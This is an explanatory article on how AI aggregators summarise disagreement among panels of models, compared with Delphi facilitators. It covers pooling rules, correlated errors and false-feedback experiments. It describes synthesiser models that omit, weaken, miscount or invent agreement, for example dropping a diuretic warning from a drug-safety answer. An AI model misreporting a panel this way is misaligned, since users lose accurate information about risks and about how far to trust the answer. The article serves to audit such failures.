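# How Aggregators Misreport Disagreement in Panels of AI Models, and How to Audit Them

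## What an aggregator does in human panels and in panels of models

An aggregator combines the answers that several people or AI models give to the same question into a single result. It can be a formula that takes an average, a person who writes a report, or another AI model. The people or models who give the answers are the panellists. The aggregator matters most when the panellists disagree, because a reader who sees only the combined result depends on the aggregator to learn that they disagreed.

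Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks an AI service whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Three models answer separately. Two reply that an occasional dose is fine for most people. The third replies that it depends on whether she also takes a diuretic (a "water pill"), because the three drugs together can injure the kidneys. A fourth model reads these answers and writes a summary, which is the only text she sees. It states that the models agree occasional ibuprofen is fine, and that she should ask a doctor if she has any concerns. The summary omits the diuretic, the one specific thing she needed to check, and she can't tell that any model mentioned it.

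The third model's warning is dissent, meaning a position, reason or (as here) qualification that only a minority of the panel holds. People who run expert panels worried about how to handle dissent decades before language models existed, especially those who used the Delphi method.

### The Delphi procedure

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, trace the method to Project Delphi, a study of expert opinion that the RAND Corporation began for the US Air Force in the early 1950s. The experts had to choose the best US industrial targets from a Soviet strategic planner's point of view and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. Because of that subject, the method stayed largely within the defence world until 1964,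 when T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer published a long-range forecast of science and technology at RAND. Their panellists suggested future developments and then estimated the year by which each had a 50 percent chance of happening.

The ordinary paper version runs like this:

1. A small team writes a questionnaire and sends it to a larger panel. Linstone and Turoff's contributors call this team the monitor; the more usual word now is facilitator.
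2. The panellists answer separately, without learning who else gave which answer.
3. The facilitator summarises the answers and builds a new questionnaire from the summary.
4. The panellists read this feedback and get at least one chance to change their answers.
5. The facilitator stops the rounds and combines the last set of answers into a group result.

OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of an online forecasting textbook, recommends stopping the rounds when the spread of answers has fallen to a satisfactory level, usually after two or three rounds. The facilitator then normally gives every expert's forecast equal weight, but watches for extreme values that could distort the result.

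Linstone and Turoff divide what happens in the rounds into four phases. In the first, the panel explores the subject, with each member adding information. In the second, it works out where its members agree and disagree, and what they mean by words such as "important" or "feasible". If the disagreement is significant, the third phase brings out the reasons behind it. The fourth is a final evaluation, after the facilitator has analysed everything and fed it back. A system that collects answers once and summarises them has no third phase. In the ibuprofen case, that phase would have sent the point about diuretics back to the other two panellists, who might well have accepted it.

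Delphi's aims were in tension from the start. RAND aimed for "the most reliable consensus of opinion of a group of experts", but one reason Linstone and Turoff give for choosing Delphi is to preserve the differences between participants, so that neither sheer numbers nor strong personalities dominate. Repeated rounds help build consensus but can make those differences harder to preserve. They also don't reliably improve the answer. In a small experiment with banking experts, reported in the same volume, Klaus Brockhoff found that the spread of answers nearly always shrank between the first round and the fifth. The best results had usually arrived by the third round, and further rounds could make them worse.

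By 1975 enough Delphis had gone wrong for Linstone and Turoff to list common reasons for failure:

- The facilitator imposes a view of the problem on the panel by specifying the questionnaire too tightly, which leaves no room for other perspectives.
- The organisers assume that a Delphi can stand in for every other kind of human communication.
- The facilitator summarises and presents the answers poorly, or fails to make sure that everyone reads the rating scales in the same way.
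- The facilitator ignores disagreements instead of exploring them. Discouraged dissenters drop out, and the result is an artificial consensus.
- The organisers underestimate how demanding the work is for panellists, whom they ought to treat, and pay, as consultants.

The departure of dissenters is the worst of these because it also removes the evidence that they disagreed. Once they have gone, the people who remain really do agree, so a facilitator can summarise the last round accurately and still give a false picture of what the original panel thought.

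### How models do the same job

Handing the facilitator's work to a machine is an old idea. Linstone and Turoff described a "real-time Delphi" in which a computer largely replaces the monitor team and compiles the results as they come in. This removed the delay between rounds, but the organisers had to define the form of the communication in advance, whereas a human team could adjust it in response to what the panel wrote. A language model seems to avoid this trade-off because it can read free text and adapt its summary accordingly, but nobody has written down the rule it follows, so nobody can inspect it.

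The simplest aggregator for a panel of models is a majority vote, which doesn't need a model. A program extracts each panellist's final answer and returns the most common one. This suits arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. With free text, someone has to decide whether "it depends on your other drugs" is a yes, a no or a third option, and the count doesn't show that decision. A vote also discards all the panellists' reasons, including those for the winning answer.

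A judge is a model that chooses one of the panel's existing answers instead of writing a new one. The user gets that panellist's answer unchanged, and a good judge can choose an answer that only one panellist gave, as it should have done in the ibuprofen case. However, the user doesn't see the other answers and can't tell how the panel divided unless the designer displays the split separately.

The fourth model in the ibuprofen case is a synthesiser, which reads the panellists' answers and writes a new combined one. It has far more freedom than a judge. It can merge claims, soften them, leave them out or add something that no panellist wrote, all in the same even prose. Linstone and Turoff's complaint about poor summarising applies fully to it.

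Some designs use several synthesisers in sequence. In Mixture-of-Agents, which researchers introduced in 2024, a first layer of models answers the question, each model in the next layer reads all of those answers and writes its own, and after a few layers a last synthesiser produces the text for the user. A minority point has to survive every rewriting. If it had a 90 percent chance of surviving each of three successive rewrites, it would reach the end about 73 percent of the time. (The real odds are harder to work out, since the models in a layer work in parallel and any one of them may carry the point forward.)

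Among methods for panels of models, debate most resembles Delphi. The models answer, read one another's answers and revise their own for a fixed number of rounds, after which a vote, a judge or a synthesiser produces the panel's answer. The models usually see each other's answers directly, without a facilitator's summary. They don't get discouraged and leave, as human dissenters do, but they can switch to the majority's answer after reading it. If they do, an aggregator that uses only the last round will report a consensus that was absent from the first.

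### Two public designs

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a feature called Model Council on 5 February 2026 (Mishra, *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*). Castellano explains in the company's help article, *What is Model Council?*, that the service sends a question to three models at once and that the user can swap these models for others. A synthesiser model then reviews their outputs and writes one combined answer showing where the models agree and differ.

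The Mainstream's *Perplexity rolls out Model Council to compare answers from multiple AI models* (2026) reports that the synthesiser produces a table of the points of agreement, the points of difference and any insight unique to one model, and that the user can also open each model's full answer. The user can't see how the synthesiser produced the table, and Castellano does not name the synthesiser or explain how it decides that two answers agree. This matters because the feature comes with advice to "Move forward with confidence" where the models converge and to dig deeper where they disagree. If the synthesiser wrongly listed the ibuprofen answers as agreeing, that advice would discourage the user from opening the originals, where she would have found the mistake.

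It is unclear whether Perplexity still offers Model Council. According to the version of Castellano's article online in June 2026, it was available only on the web and only on the Max ($200 a month) and Enterprise Max plans. By August, Perplexity did not list it among the Max plan's key features. The company also did not mention it in its announcements from mid-July to early November, which Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. In one of these, dated 6 November, Perplexity introduced an "ultra" setting for developers that runs three agents on a task in parallel and merges their findings. Perplexity promised broad coverage but did not mention showing where the agents differed.

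The other design, llm-council, is a hobby project that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put on GitHub in November 2025. Language Log's *LLM Council* quotes his description of its three stages: the program sends a question to several models, asks them to review and rank each other's work, and has a "Chairman LLM" produce the final response. It therefore mixes types, with judging in the second stage and synthesis in the third. Karpathy wrote it over a weekend, largely with AI assistants, and VentureBeat quotes his warning, "I'm not going to support it in any way".

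The program is unsupported, but it hides less than Model Council does. It runs on the user's own computer and its code is public, so anyone who installs it can read the instructions that the chairman receives. The interface shows each model's first answer in a separate tab. Users can therefore tell when the chairman's final answer omits a point from one of the first answers, but they can't see why.

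*The Star Chamber*, a Mozilla.ai tool that has several models review the same code, also sorts their comments into agreements, disagreements and points that only one model raised.

### The facilitator and the model side by side

| | Delphi facilitator | Model aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | Anonymous answers over two or more rounds | The panellists' answers, often from a single round |
| Decides | What to ask next, what to feed back, when to stop, how to combine | Which answers or claims to keep, how to word them, whether to mention a split |
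| Publishes | Feedback to the panel after each round, then a group result | One answer to the user, sometimes with a table of differences or the original answers |
| Who could notice an error | The panellists, who read the feedback and know what they wrote | The user, if the originals are available and she opens them |

The likeness is weakest in the last row. Linstone and Turoff did not regard the honesty of the monitor team as a problem peculiar to Delphi, and they thought misrepresentation was probably more likely to be discovered in a Delphi summary than in an ordinary group report. Experiments on what facilitators tell panels are a better guide to how far to trust that judgement. But their reasoning is sensible, since a Delphi panellist can read the feedback and object. In a panel of models that answers once, the three models never read the fourth one's summary. A designer could send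 the draft back and ask each model to check the account of its own answer, though neither Castellano's description nor Karpathy's includes this step.

Facilitators also have employers, sponsors and reputations, which can distort a report. A model has no career to protect, but training may still have biased it, for example towards confident wording or towards answers that resemble its own. The second bias is a real possibility because the aggregator may be the same model as one of the panellists. In Karpathy's default settings, Gemini 3 Pro is both a member of the council and its chair. In the standard Delphi, by contrast, the monitor team writes the questionnaire and a separate group of respondents fills it in.

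However, a model is far easier to investigate than a human facilitator. A researcher can give it the same three answers a thousand times, shuffle their order, change which panellist dissents, and count how often the dissent reaches the final text. A facilitator couldn't repeat the task that many times, and would remember earlier attempts.

### Faithful reports and correct reports

That kind of counting needs a standard, which can be either faithfulness or correctness. A report is faithful if it correctly states which positions the panel held, how many panellists held each one, and why they held it. It is correct if its conclusion is true.

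Suppose the woman with the sore back does take a diuretic. A summary might accurately report that two of the three models approved of the ibuprofen and one warned about diuretics, then side with the majority and wrongly conclude that she can take it. Another summary might report that all three models warned against the combination. Its conclusion is sound and she is safer for reading it, but only one model gave that warning. When she asks about something else next week, she will trust the panel's unanimity more than she should.

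An aggregator can overrule a panel openly by reporting the split between the panellists and then giving its own answer. The user usually can't check the conclusion herself, so the split is some of the only evidence she has about how far to rely on it. If a service promises only a good answer, there is a fair case for leaving the split out and letting the fourth model overrule the panel when its answer is better, because the user wants to know about her kidneys. That case is weaker if the service promises to show where models agree.

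Some questions have no correct answer. Linstone and Turoff say Delphi can be used to expose people's priorities among personal values and to set out the pros and cons of policy options. A report on such questions can be judged only by how faithfully it represents what the panelists said.

An investigator can test correctness against the true answer alone, and faithfulness against the panellists' original answers alone. A benchmark that scores only final answers would give a perfect score to the summary that falsely reported a unanimous warning.

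## How combining answers can hide or misstate disagreement

Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question and an aggregator reports only the majority answer, which is yes. The models can answer in 32 different ways, and 16 of those produce this report. All five models answered yes in only one of the 16. In ten of them, two models answered no, so a single changed vote could have reversed the result. Someone who reads only "yes" can't tell whether the panel was unanimous or split three to two.

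Any aggregator that leaves something out can give the same report for many different panels, which is why its faults are hard to see. For example, "The models agree that occasional ibuprofen is fine" can be a faithful summary of one panel and a false summary of another. Readers can tell which it is only by checking the panellists' own answers.

### Averages

Suppose five panellists estimate the probability that a bridge will have to close within ten years. Four answer 0.1 and one answers 0.9. An aggregator could report the mean or the median (the middle answer when all five are in order), or it could average the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) distinguishes linear pooling, which averages the probabilities,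 from logarithmic pooling, which averages the log-odds. The log-odds here are about −2.2 for each of the four and +2.2 for the fifth, so their average is −1.32, which converts back to a probability of 0.21.

| Method | Four at 0.1, one at 0.9 | Four at 0.1, one at 0.999 | Four at 0.00001, one at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00001 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.00004 |

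None of the three results for the bridge shows the split. The mean would also be 0.26 if all five panellists had answered 0.26, but four of them gave lower answers and the fifth gave a much higher one. The median would be 0.10 whatever the fifth panellist had answered.

The methods also give a dissenter very different amounts of influence, and which one gives the most depends on the numbers. If a dissenter raises its answer from 0.9 to 0.999, the mean barely moves but the average of log-odds nearly doubles. With rare events, a dissenter can dominate the mean. When four panellists put a risk at 1 in 100,000 and one puts it at 1 in 100, the mean is about 1 in 500, some 200 times the median, and the one high estimate supplies more than 99 percent of it. In a study of earthquake hazard, one expert dominated the mean in this way. Reporting only the mean would make the panel as a whole seem worried,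 while reporting only the median would hide the one high estimate.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the correct rule for combining answers depends on what the numbers mean and how their sources are related. If the panellists have read an ambiguous question in different ways and only one reading applies, the aggregator should take a mean, weighted by how likely each reading is. If they are all repeating the same evidence, it should average the log-odds. If each has seen separate evidence and started from even odds, it should multiply the odds. For the bridge, multiplying gives odds of 1 to 729, or a probability of about 0.001. The same five answers can therefore justify 0.26 or 0.001, and the aggregator can't tell which is correct from the answers alone.

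A test that scores only yes-or-no decisions can miss differences between methods of combining answers. For two reports of 0.3 and 0.8, Tammet and colleagues get 0.55 from the mean, 0.57 from the average of log-odds and 0.63 from multiplying the odds. All three are above one half, so they lead to the same decision and the same score.

### The discursive dilemma

Majority votes can also go wrong when the claims are logically connected. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take an example from legal scholarship in which three human judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

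| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority row combines a valid contract and a breach with no liability. The law rules out that combination, and no judge holds it. This is the discursive dilemma. A synthesiser that goes through the panel's answers claim by claim and keeps whatever most panellists assert would write the majority row. The contradiction is much easier to miss in a long answer than in a small table, because the premises may be near the top and the conclusion several paragraphs later.

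List and Pettit describe two ways for the court to avoid the contradiction. It can count only the votes on liability, in which case the defendant is found not liable. Or it can count the votes on the premises and work out the conclusion from them, which makes him liable even though two of the three judges think he isn't.

Starting from the premises can even overturn a unanimous view. In another of their examples, three workers in an employee-owned company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would agree if the danger were serious, the device effective and the loss of pay bearable, but each rejects a different one of these conditions. Every condition therefore has a two-to-one majority, and a report based on those majorities recommends a sacrifice that all three workers oppose.

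Counting only the conclusions is safer but still hides disagreement about the reasons. Two of the three judges find the defendant not liable, but those two contradict each other on both premises. A reader who sees only the count would naturally assume that they agree about why.

A cleverer voting rule won't solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can meet all of these conditions at once:

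- It accepts any combination of views, provided that each member's own views are rational.
- It treats all members equally.
- It settles every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition.
- Its collective view is always complete and consistent, and includes whatever follows logically from it.

But the theorem is about groups that must arrive at one collective view, and an aggregator that may report disagreement doesn't have to. It could write that two of the three judges find the defendant not liable, one because there was no contract and the other because there was no breach. That sentence is accurate and hardly longer than the misleading versions.

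### Agreement as evidence

An aggregator can also report agreement accurately but overstate how strongly it supports the answer. Suppose three panellists are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2 percent of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4 percent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as a single panellist.

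The difference is larger when the panel is unanimous. When three independent panellists all give the same answer, they are right about 98.5 percent of the time. Panellists who always err together are always unanimous, and they are right only 80 percent of the time. "All three models agree" is an accurate report of either panel, but it is much weaker evidence that the answer is right when the panellists err together.

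Correlation also changes how much a lone dissent matters. Suppose five panellists, each 80 percent accurate, split four to one. If all five err independently, the four have about a 98.5 percent chance of being right, and an aggregator that drops the dissent does little harm. If the four always err together, they count as one panellist and are no more likely to be right than the dissenter, so an aggregator that drops the dissent discards half of the evidence.

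Real panels fall between these extremes. A standard summary is the effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of panellists and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. This number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the matching result for the variance of the share of panellists who are right. As the panel grows, this variance shrinks towards zero if errors are independent, but levels off if they stay positively correlated, so adding panellists no longer makes a majority steadily more reliable.

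In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify the logical relation between pairs of sentences. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 human annotators. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, which would mean the models are less wrong than the figures suggest but still not independent.

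Using better models doesn't solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Although the models come from three different companies, their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which leaves about 1.4 effective votes instead of three. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had already found this pattern in older models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance, and errors coincided more among more accurate models.

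Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number of votes does not predict how accurate a majority will be. Their three frontier judges voted correctly on 93.3 percent of the pairs, while a mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models had 3.8 effective votes but voted correctly on only 91.5 percent. The number is a guide to how much extra confidence agreement should add, which is little for the three frontier judges.

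The majority answer is sometimes less accurate than the best model in the panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent.

Agreement between models is much better evidence that an answer is right when wrong answers vary. A hard mathematics problem has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so models that make different mistakes rarely give the same wrong answer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested this on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For each problem, every selection method chose from the same twelve candidate solutions, all written by one model. Choosing the answer that a panel of different models agreed on scored 56.7 percent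 on the 2024 problems, the highest score possible with those candidates. Choosing the most common of the twelve answers scored 36.7 percent. There were only 30 problems, but the panel also did better on larger sets.

Liu also measured the share of questions on which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer, an error that comparing the models' answers can't detect. It was zero on the AIME problems, 3 percent on graduate-level science questions and 14 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Perplexity's advice to "move forward with confidence" where models converge would therefore be reasonable for some subjects and risky for others. Such advice needs to be based on how often the panel is unanimously wrong about that kind of question.

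### Ways to misstate dissent

An aggregator that writes prose can misstate dissent in six main ways. The examples below reuse the ibuprofen panel, where one of the three models warned about diuretics, except for the last example, which needs a bigger panel.

- Omission: the aggregator leaves the dissent out. *The summary states that an occasional dose is fine and does not mention diuretics.*
- Weakening: the aggregator keeps the dissent but makes it milder or less certain. *The warning about kidney injury becomes a remark that people on diuretics "may want to take a little care".*
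- A wrong count or wrong holder: the aggregator misstates how many panellists held the view, or which ones. *The summary credits the warning to two models instead of one.*
- Reasons stripped out: the aggregator reports the position without its grounds. *The summary notes that one model advised against ibuprofen with a diuretic, but omits the kidneys, so the user can't judge how serious the objection is.*
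- Invented agreement: the aggregator attributes to the whole panel a view that only some of it held, or that nobody held. *The summary states that all three models consider the combination safe.*
- Inflation: the aggregator gives a fringe view more weight than it had. *Nineteen models approve the dose, one objects because it has confused ibuprofen with another drug, and the summary calls the panel "divided".*

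These faults can occur together. Omitting an objection often leads to invented agreement, because "the models agree" then seems a natural way to begin. The faults are still worth counting separately, since an aggregator could mention every objection and get all the numbers wrong.

Reports written by people also leave out some experts' views. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than consensus documents such as risk assessments show. According to the study, one advantage of asking experts individually is that a view is heard even if only one or two people raise it.

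Weakening is harder to measure, because people disagree about what hedging words mean. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (2014), M. Granger Morgan reports that when members of a committee of science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers to such words, the lowest probability they would call "likely" differed between members by a factor of about 10,000. If a panellist writes "likely" and the synthesiser changes it to "possible", nobody can say precisely how much of the warning is lost. Where a panellist has given a number, the aggregator should keep it.

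Reducing omission can increase inflation, and vice versa. Suppose a panel has 20 members, each with an independent 5 percent chance of adding a stray false claim. About 64 percent of such panels will contain at least one. An aggregator that reports every minority claim on equal terms will often give false claims prominence, while one that drops every claim with a single supporter will lose the warning about diuretics. Stating how many panellists made a claim, and why, helps with both problems because readers can then judge a lone claim by the reason behind it.

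### Whether to combine the answers at all

Some specialists in expert elicitation, the careful questioning of experts about things nobody knows for certain, prefer not to combine the answers. Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks it is generally better to show the range of the experts' judgements. If the experts have very different ideas of how the underlying science works, the combined distribution may not represent what any of them believes.

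He is firmest about results that will go into a non-linear model, whose output does not change in proportion to its input. The danger exists even when each expert gives a single number. If one expert expects a flood of 2 metres and another expects 4, the average is 3. A sea wall that can hold back 3.5 metres of water looks adequate based on the average, although one of the two experts expects the town to flood.

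Morgan also thinks that organisers usually choose experts to cover all the major perspectives in a field, not to form a representative sample of it. This undermines head counts as well as averages. If the organisers invited one expert from each of five schools of thought, a split of four to one doesn't measure how many specialists hold each view. A panel of models has the same problem, because its designer chose the members, perhaps for their price or reputation.

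One reason to combine answers is that somebody has to act on them. A regulator must set one limit, and the woman with the sore back must decide whether to take the ibuprofen. If the aggregator doesn't weigh the answers, she will have to do it herself, and she may trust whichever she read first. Combining can also improve accuracy, as it did for the three panellists whose errors were independent. Free-text answers are also hard to compare side by side, a problem Morgan's experts mostly avoided because their probability distributions for the same quantity fit on one chart. Three long medical answers have no common scale, and many users won't read them all.

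A report can help reconcile the two sides by giving both a combined answer and the individual ones. *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023) describes how European food-safety assessors reviewing bisphenol A, a chemical used in some food packaging, combined their experts' judgements in two ways. One was an unweighted average, and the other was an envelope, which runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any expert gave at each dose.

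An envelope, which gives the lowest and highest answers, shows more of the disagreement than an average but not how many panellists hold each view. The bridge panel's envelope would run from 0.1 to 0.9, as it would if four panellists had said 0.9 and only one had said 0.1. Listing the five answers takes no more room and shows the full distribution, so there is seldom a good reason to publish only the combined figure when answers are numbers. With free text, the aggregator has to leave something out. The best it can do is give the combined answer along with each position, its level of support, the main reason for it, and a link to the original answers.

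None of this reasoning shows how often aggregators misstate dissent, because any frequency derived from theory depends on the assumptions used. If each of the three judges decided each premise by tossing a fair coin, the discursive dilemma would arise in 6 of the 64 cases, or about 9 percent. If each judge instead had a 90 percent chance of accepting each premise, the figure would be about 4 percent, and if they always voted alike it would be zero. Nor can a theorem establish how often a synthesiser drops a warning, since that depends on the model, its instructions and the question.

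## Experiments on what facilitators tell human panels

Delphi panellists read the facilitator's summary of their answers before answering again, so a mistake in the summary can influence their new answers. Several researchers have tested how easily this happens by deliberately giving panels false summaries.

### False feedback

In the 1970s, two groups of thirty US Air Force officers, all studying for a master's degree in business administration, took part in a Delphi on thirty factual statements. Between rounds, the first group received false statistics about its own answers to fifteen of the statements, and the second group received false statistics about its answers to the other fifteen. For every statement, the experimenter could therefore compare thirty officers who had seen a false summary with thirty similar officers who hadn't. Answers shift between rounds anyway, so with only one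 group the experimenter couldn't have told how much of the shift the false statistics caused.

The experimenter largely succeeded in leading the panel to a chosen number for each falsified statement, and extra rounds increased the success. A similar study with other officers, on questions of value instead of fact, had the same outcome. The false figures also changed how far the answers converged and how soon they settled. This is a problem for the common practice of stopping the rounds once answers have settled, because a panel can settle on a number that the facilitator made up.

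The officers may have moved because they knew little about the statements. That explanation is less plausible for *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique* (Tolon, 2005), whose panellists had backgrounds in mathematics and estimated the areas of irregular shapes, a task well within their competence. Tolon gave them an invented figure as the group's answer. Most moved their estimates towards it, and repeating the rounds strengthened the effect. Tolon concluded that knowing the subject isn't enough to make someone a good Delphi panellist.

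Another experiment continued to follow its panel after the organisers stopped giving it false results. In a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer describe a Delphi in which 21 participants rated the importance of nine goals for a proposed transport link on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the organisers falsified the results for the goal of keeping construction and operating costs low. They chose this goal because the participants had largely agreed about it, so the false figures would surprise most of them. Each participant saw a chart of the supposed ratings and their mean, which the organisers had moved well down the scale, with no comments from other participants to explain it.

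A participant who saw this could ignore it, could rate the goal higher than before to pull the group's mean back up, or could move towards the false mean. Enough participants moved towards it to shift the whole distribution. Scheibe and colleagues measured such shifts by subtracting one round's chart from the next, column by column, and adding up the differences. They halved the total, since one person who changes a rating alters two columns, and divided it by the number of participants. Between the first and second rounds, ratings of the falsified goal changed by 38 percent, or about eight people out of 21. Ratings of the other eight goals each changed by less than 30 percent.

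In the next round the participants saw the true second-round ratings, and some raised their own ratings again. The chapter describes the third-round distribution as similar to the first, apart from a slight lasting shift towards lower importance. The measurements suggest that the lie had a larger lasting effect. The distribution changed by 14 percent, or three people, between the second and third rounds. Since it had changed by eight people between the first and second, the third must still have differed from the first by at least five.

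Extra rounds strengthened the lie's effect on the officers and on Tolon's mathematicians but weakened it in the transport study, most likely because of what the participants read next. In the transport study, they next saw honest figures, which were closer to what they had originally thought. Scheibe and colleagues suggest that people took this as a sign that the group was moving towards their view, and felt free to return to it. If a facilitator makes a mistake in only one round, accurate feedback in the next can undo part of its effect. A facilitator with a consistent bias would repeat the mistake each time, so more rounds would make things worse.

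OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, lists the transport study with two other experiments that used false first-round results, one by Cyphert and Gant and one by Francis. In all three, the panel's second-round mean moved toward the false results. OBrien concluded that a Delphi can guide opinion as well as collect it.

### Whether panellists can catch a false summary

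These results count against Linstone and Turoff's view that a Delphi makes misrepresentation easier to discover. Panellists can check the feedback against what they wrote, but each knows only their own answer. Someone in a panel of 21 who gave a rating of 6 on a scale from 1 to 9 can infer only that the true mean is between 1.2 and 8.9, which is almost the whole scale. A chart is a little easier to check, because the person who chose 6 knows it is wrong if it shows nobody at 6. But a facilitator who falsifies the chart carefully would leave at least one answer there.

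With written feedback, the panellist who raised the danger of diuretics can see that her point was left out if the summary doesn't mention them, though she can't tell whether the facilitator treated the others fairly. Linstone and Turoff's argument therefore applies better to reasons than to numbers, and the false-feedback experiments mainly used numbers.

The experiments gave conflicting results on whether falling confidence could warn a facilitator that something was wrong. The officers who received false statistics became less confident overall, whether they had started out sure or unsure. Most of Tolon's panellists became more confident as the rounds went on, while moving towards a figure that Tolon had invented. The tasks may explain the difference, since a mathematician can look at a shape again and persuade herself that the new estimate fits, whereas an officer who is unsure of a fact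 has nothing to look at. A facilitator therefore can't treat high confidence in the last round as a sign that the feedback was sound. Low confidence is weak evidence that the feedback was false, because a hard question could equally cause it.

The distance between an officer's first answer and the reported median didn't consistently predict the change in confidence either, although the officers whom the false figures contradicted most might have been expected to lose the most confidence.

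### Convergence and accuracy

Honest feedback also draws people together. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports a series of experiments at RAND in which opinions usually converged markedly, with a wide spread in the first round shrinking in each later round. But a panel can converge on a wrong answer, as the false-feedback experiments show, and even with honest feedback the spread can shrink without the group's answer improving. Organisers of Delphi studies have nonetheless often treated convergence as success.

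It is usually sensible for a panellist to move towards an honest median. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion*, notes that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the panel is. If the true figure is above the median, everyone who answered at or below the median, which is at least half of the panel, is at least as far from the truth as the median is. The same argument works if the true figure is below. A panellist who has no reason to think herself better informed than the rest therefore does well to give the median some weight. This makes Tolon's mathematicians look less foolish, since they followed a habit that works when the facilitator is honest.

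If everyone moves towards the median, the median stays the same. Suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 50, and answer 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90. The median is 30. After seeing it, each person moves halfway towards it, and the answers become 20, 25, 30, 45 and 60.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Range of answers | 80 | 40 |
| Average error of the individuals | 28 | 18 |
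| Median | 30 | 30 |
| Error of the median | 20 | 20 |

The range has halved and the individual estimates have improved by 10 on average, but the group's median is as wrong as before. The median can improve only if the person who gave it changes their estimate or someone else moves across it. For either to happen, people must respond to something besides the median, such as their own knowledge or another panellist's argument.

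In Dalkey's 1969 experiments, anonymous feedback more often than not made a group's estimate more accurate, while face-to-face discussion more often made it less accurate. The experiments were large for their time. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students from the University of California, Los Angeles, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-type questions whose answers the experimenters knew but the students didn't. How much people changed their answers depended on how far they were from the group's median and from the truth. A group can become more accurate as it converges if members nearer the truth change their answers less than those farther from it.

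Dalkey also found that the group's average error rose roughly linearly with the spread of first-round answers, so that spread gives a reader some idea of how far to trust the group's estimate. Later spreads are harder to interpret because the feedback has narrowed them. Scheibe and colleagues cite work by Dalkey and others on what they call "over consensus", in which the spread shrinks faster than the error does. Suppose a panel's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 in the first round and its median is wrong by 10. By the third round, the standard deviation is 5 and the median is wrong by 8. The median is slightly more accurate, but its error has grown from half a standard deviation to 1.6 standard deviations. A reader who judged the uncertainty from the third-round spread would be more misled than one who used the first-round spread.

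Participants who converge may also do so without changing their minds. After the transport study, Scheibe and colleagues asked the participants what they thought of it. Those whose final ratings matched the most common value tended to be less satisfied with the process and to find it harder to exchange ideas through the feedback. The researchers say they can't tell cause from effect, but they suspect that anonymity may have encouraged some participants to conform in their ratings while keeping their original opinions. If so, a planner who relied on that consensus would discover the disagreement later, when the participants objected to the plan. The suspicion fits a finding OBrien cites from two other research groups, that convergence tends to decay when more time passes between rounds.

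Scheibe and his co-authors proposed that facilitators stop when the distribution of answers no longer changes much, rather than wait for agreement. They set the threshold at 15 percent on the measure described above because answers moved about that much even among participants who already held the most common view. By the third round, eight of their nine goals had passed this test. A panel that has split into two firm camps also passes, so the facilitator can stop and report the split. Under a rule that waits for agreement, the same panel would need more rounds, with more pressure on the smaller camp.

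### What to put in the feedback

Feedback can improve answers or only bring them closer together, and which it does probably depends on its content. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) tested two changes to the usual feedback, which shows panellists the median and the quartiles (the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers). Two groups answered 20 general-knowledge questions and could revise their answers after the feedback. Telling panellists their own percentile, which shows where they stand in the group, brought no improvement over the usual feedback. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles made the answers significantly more accurate, and people changed more of them.

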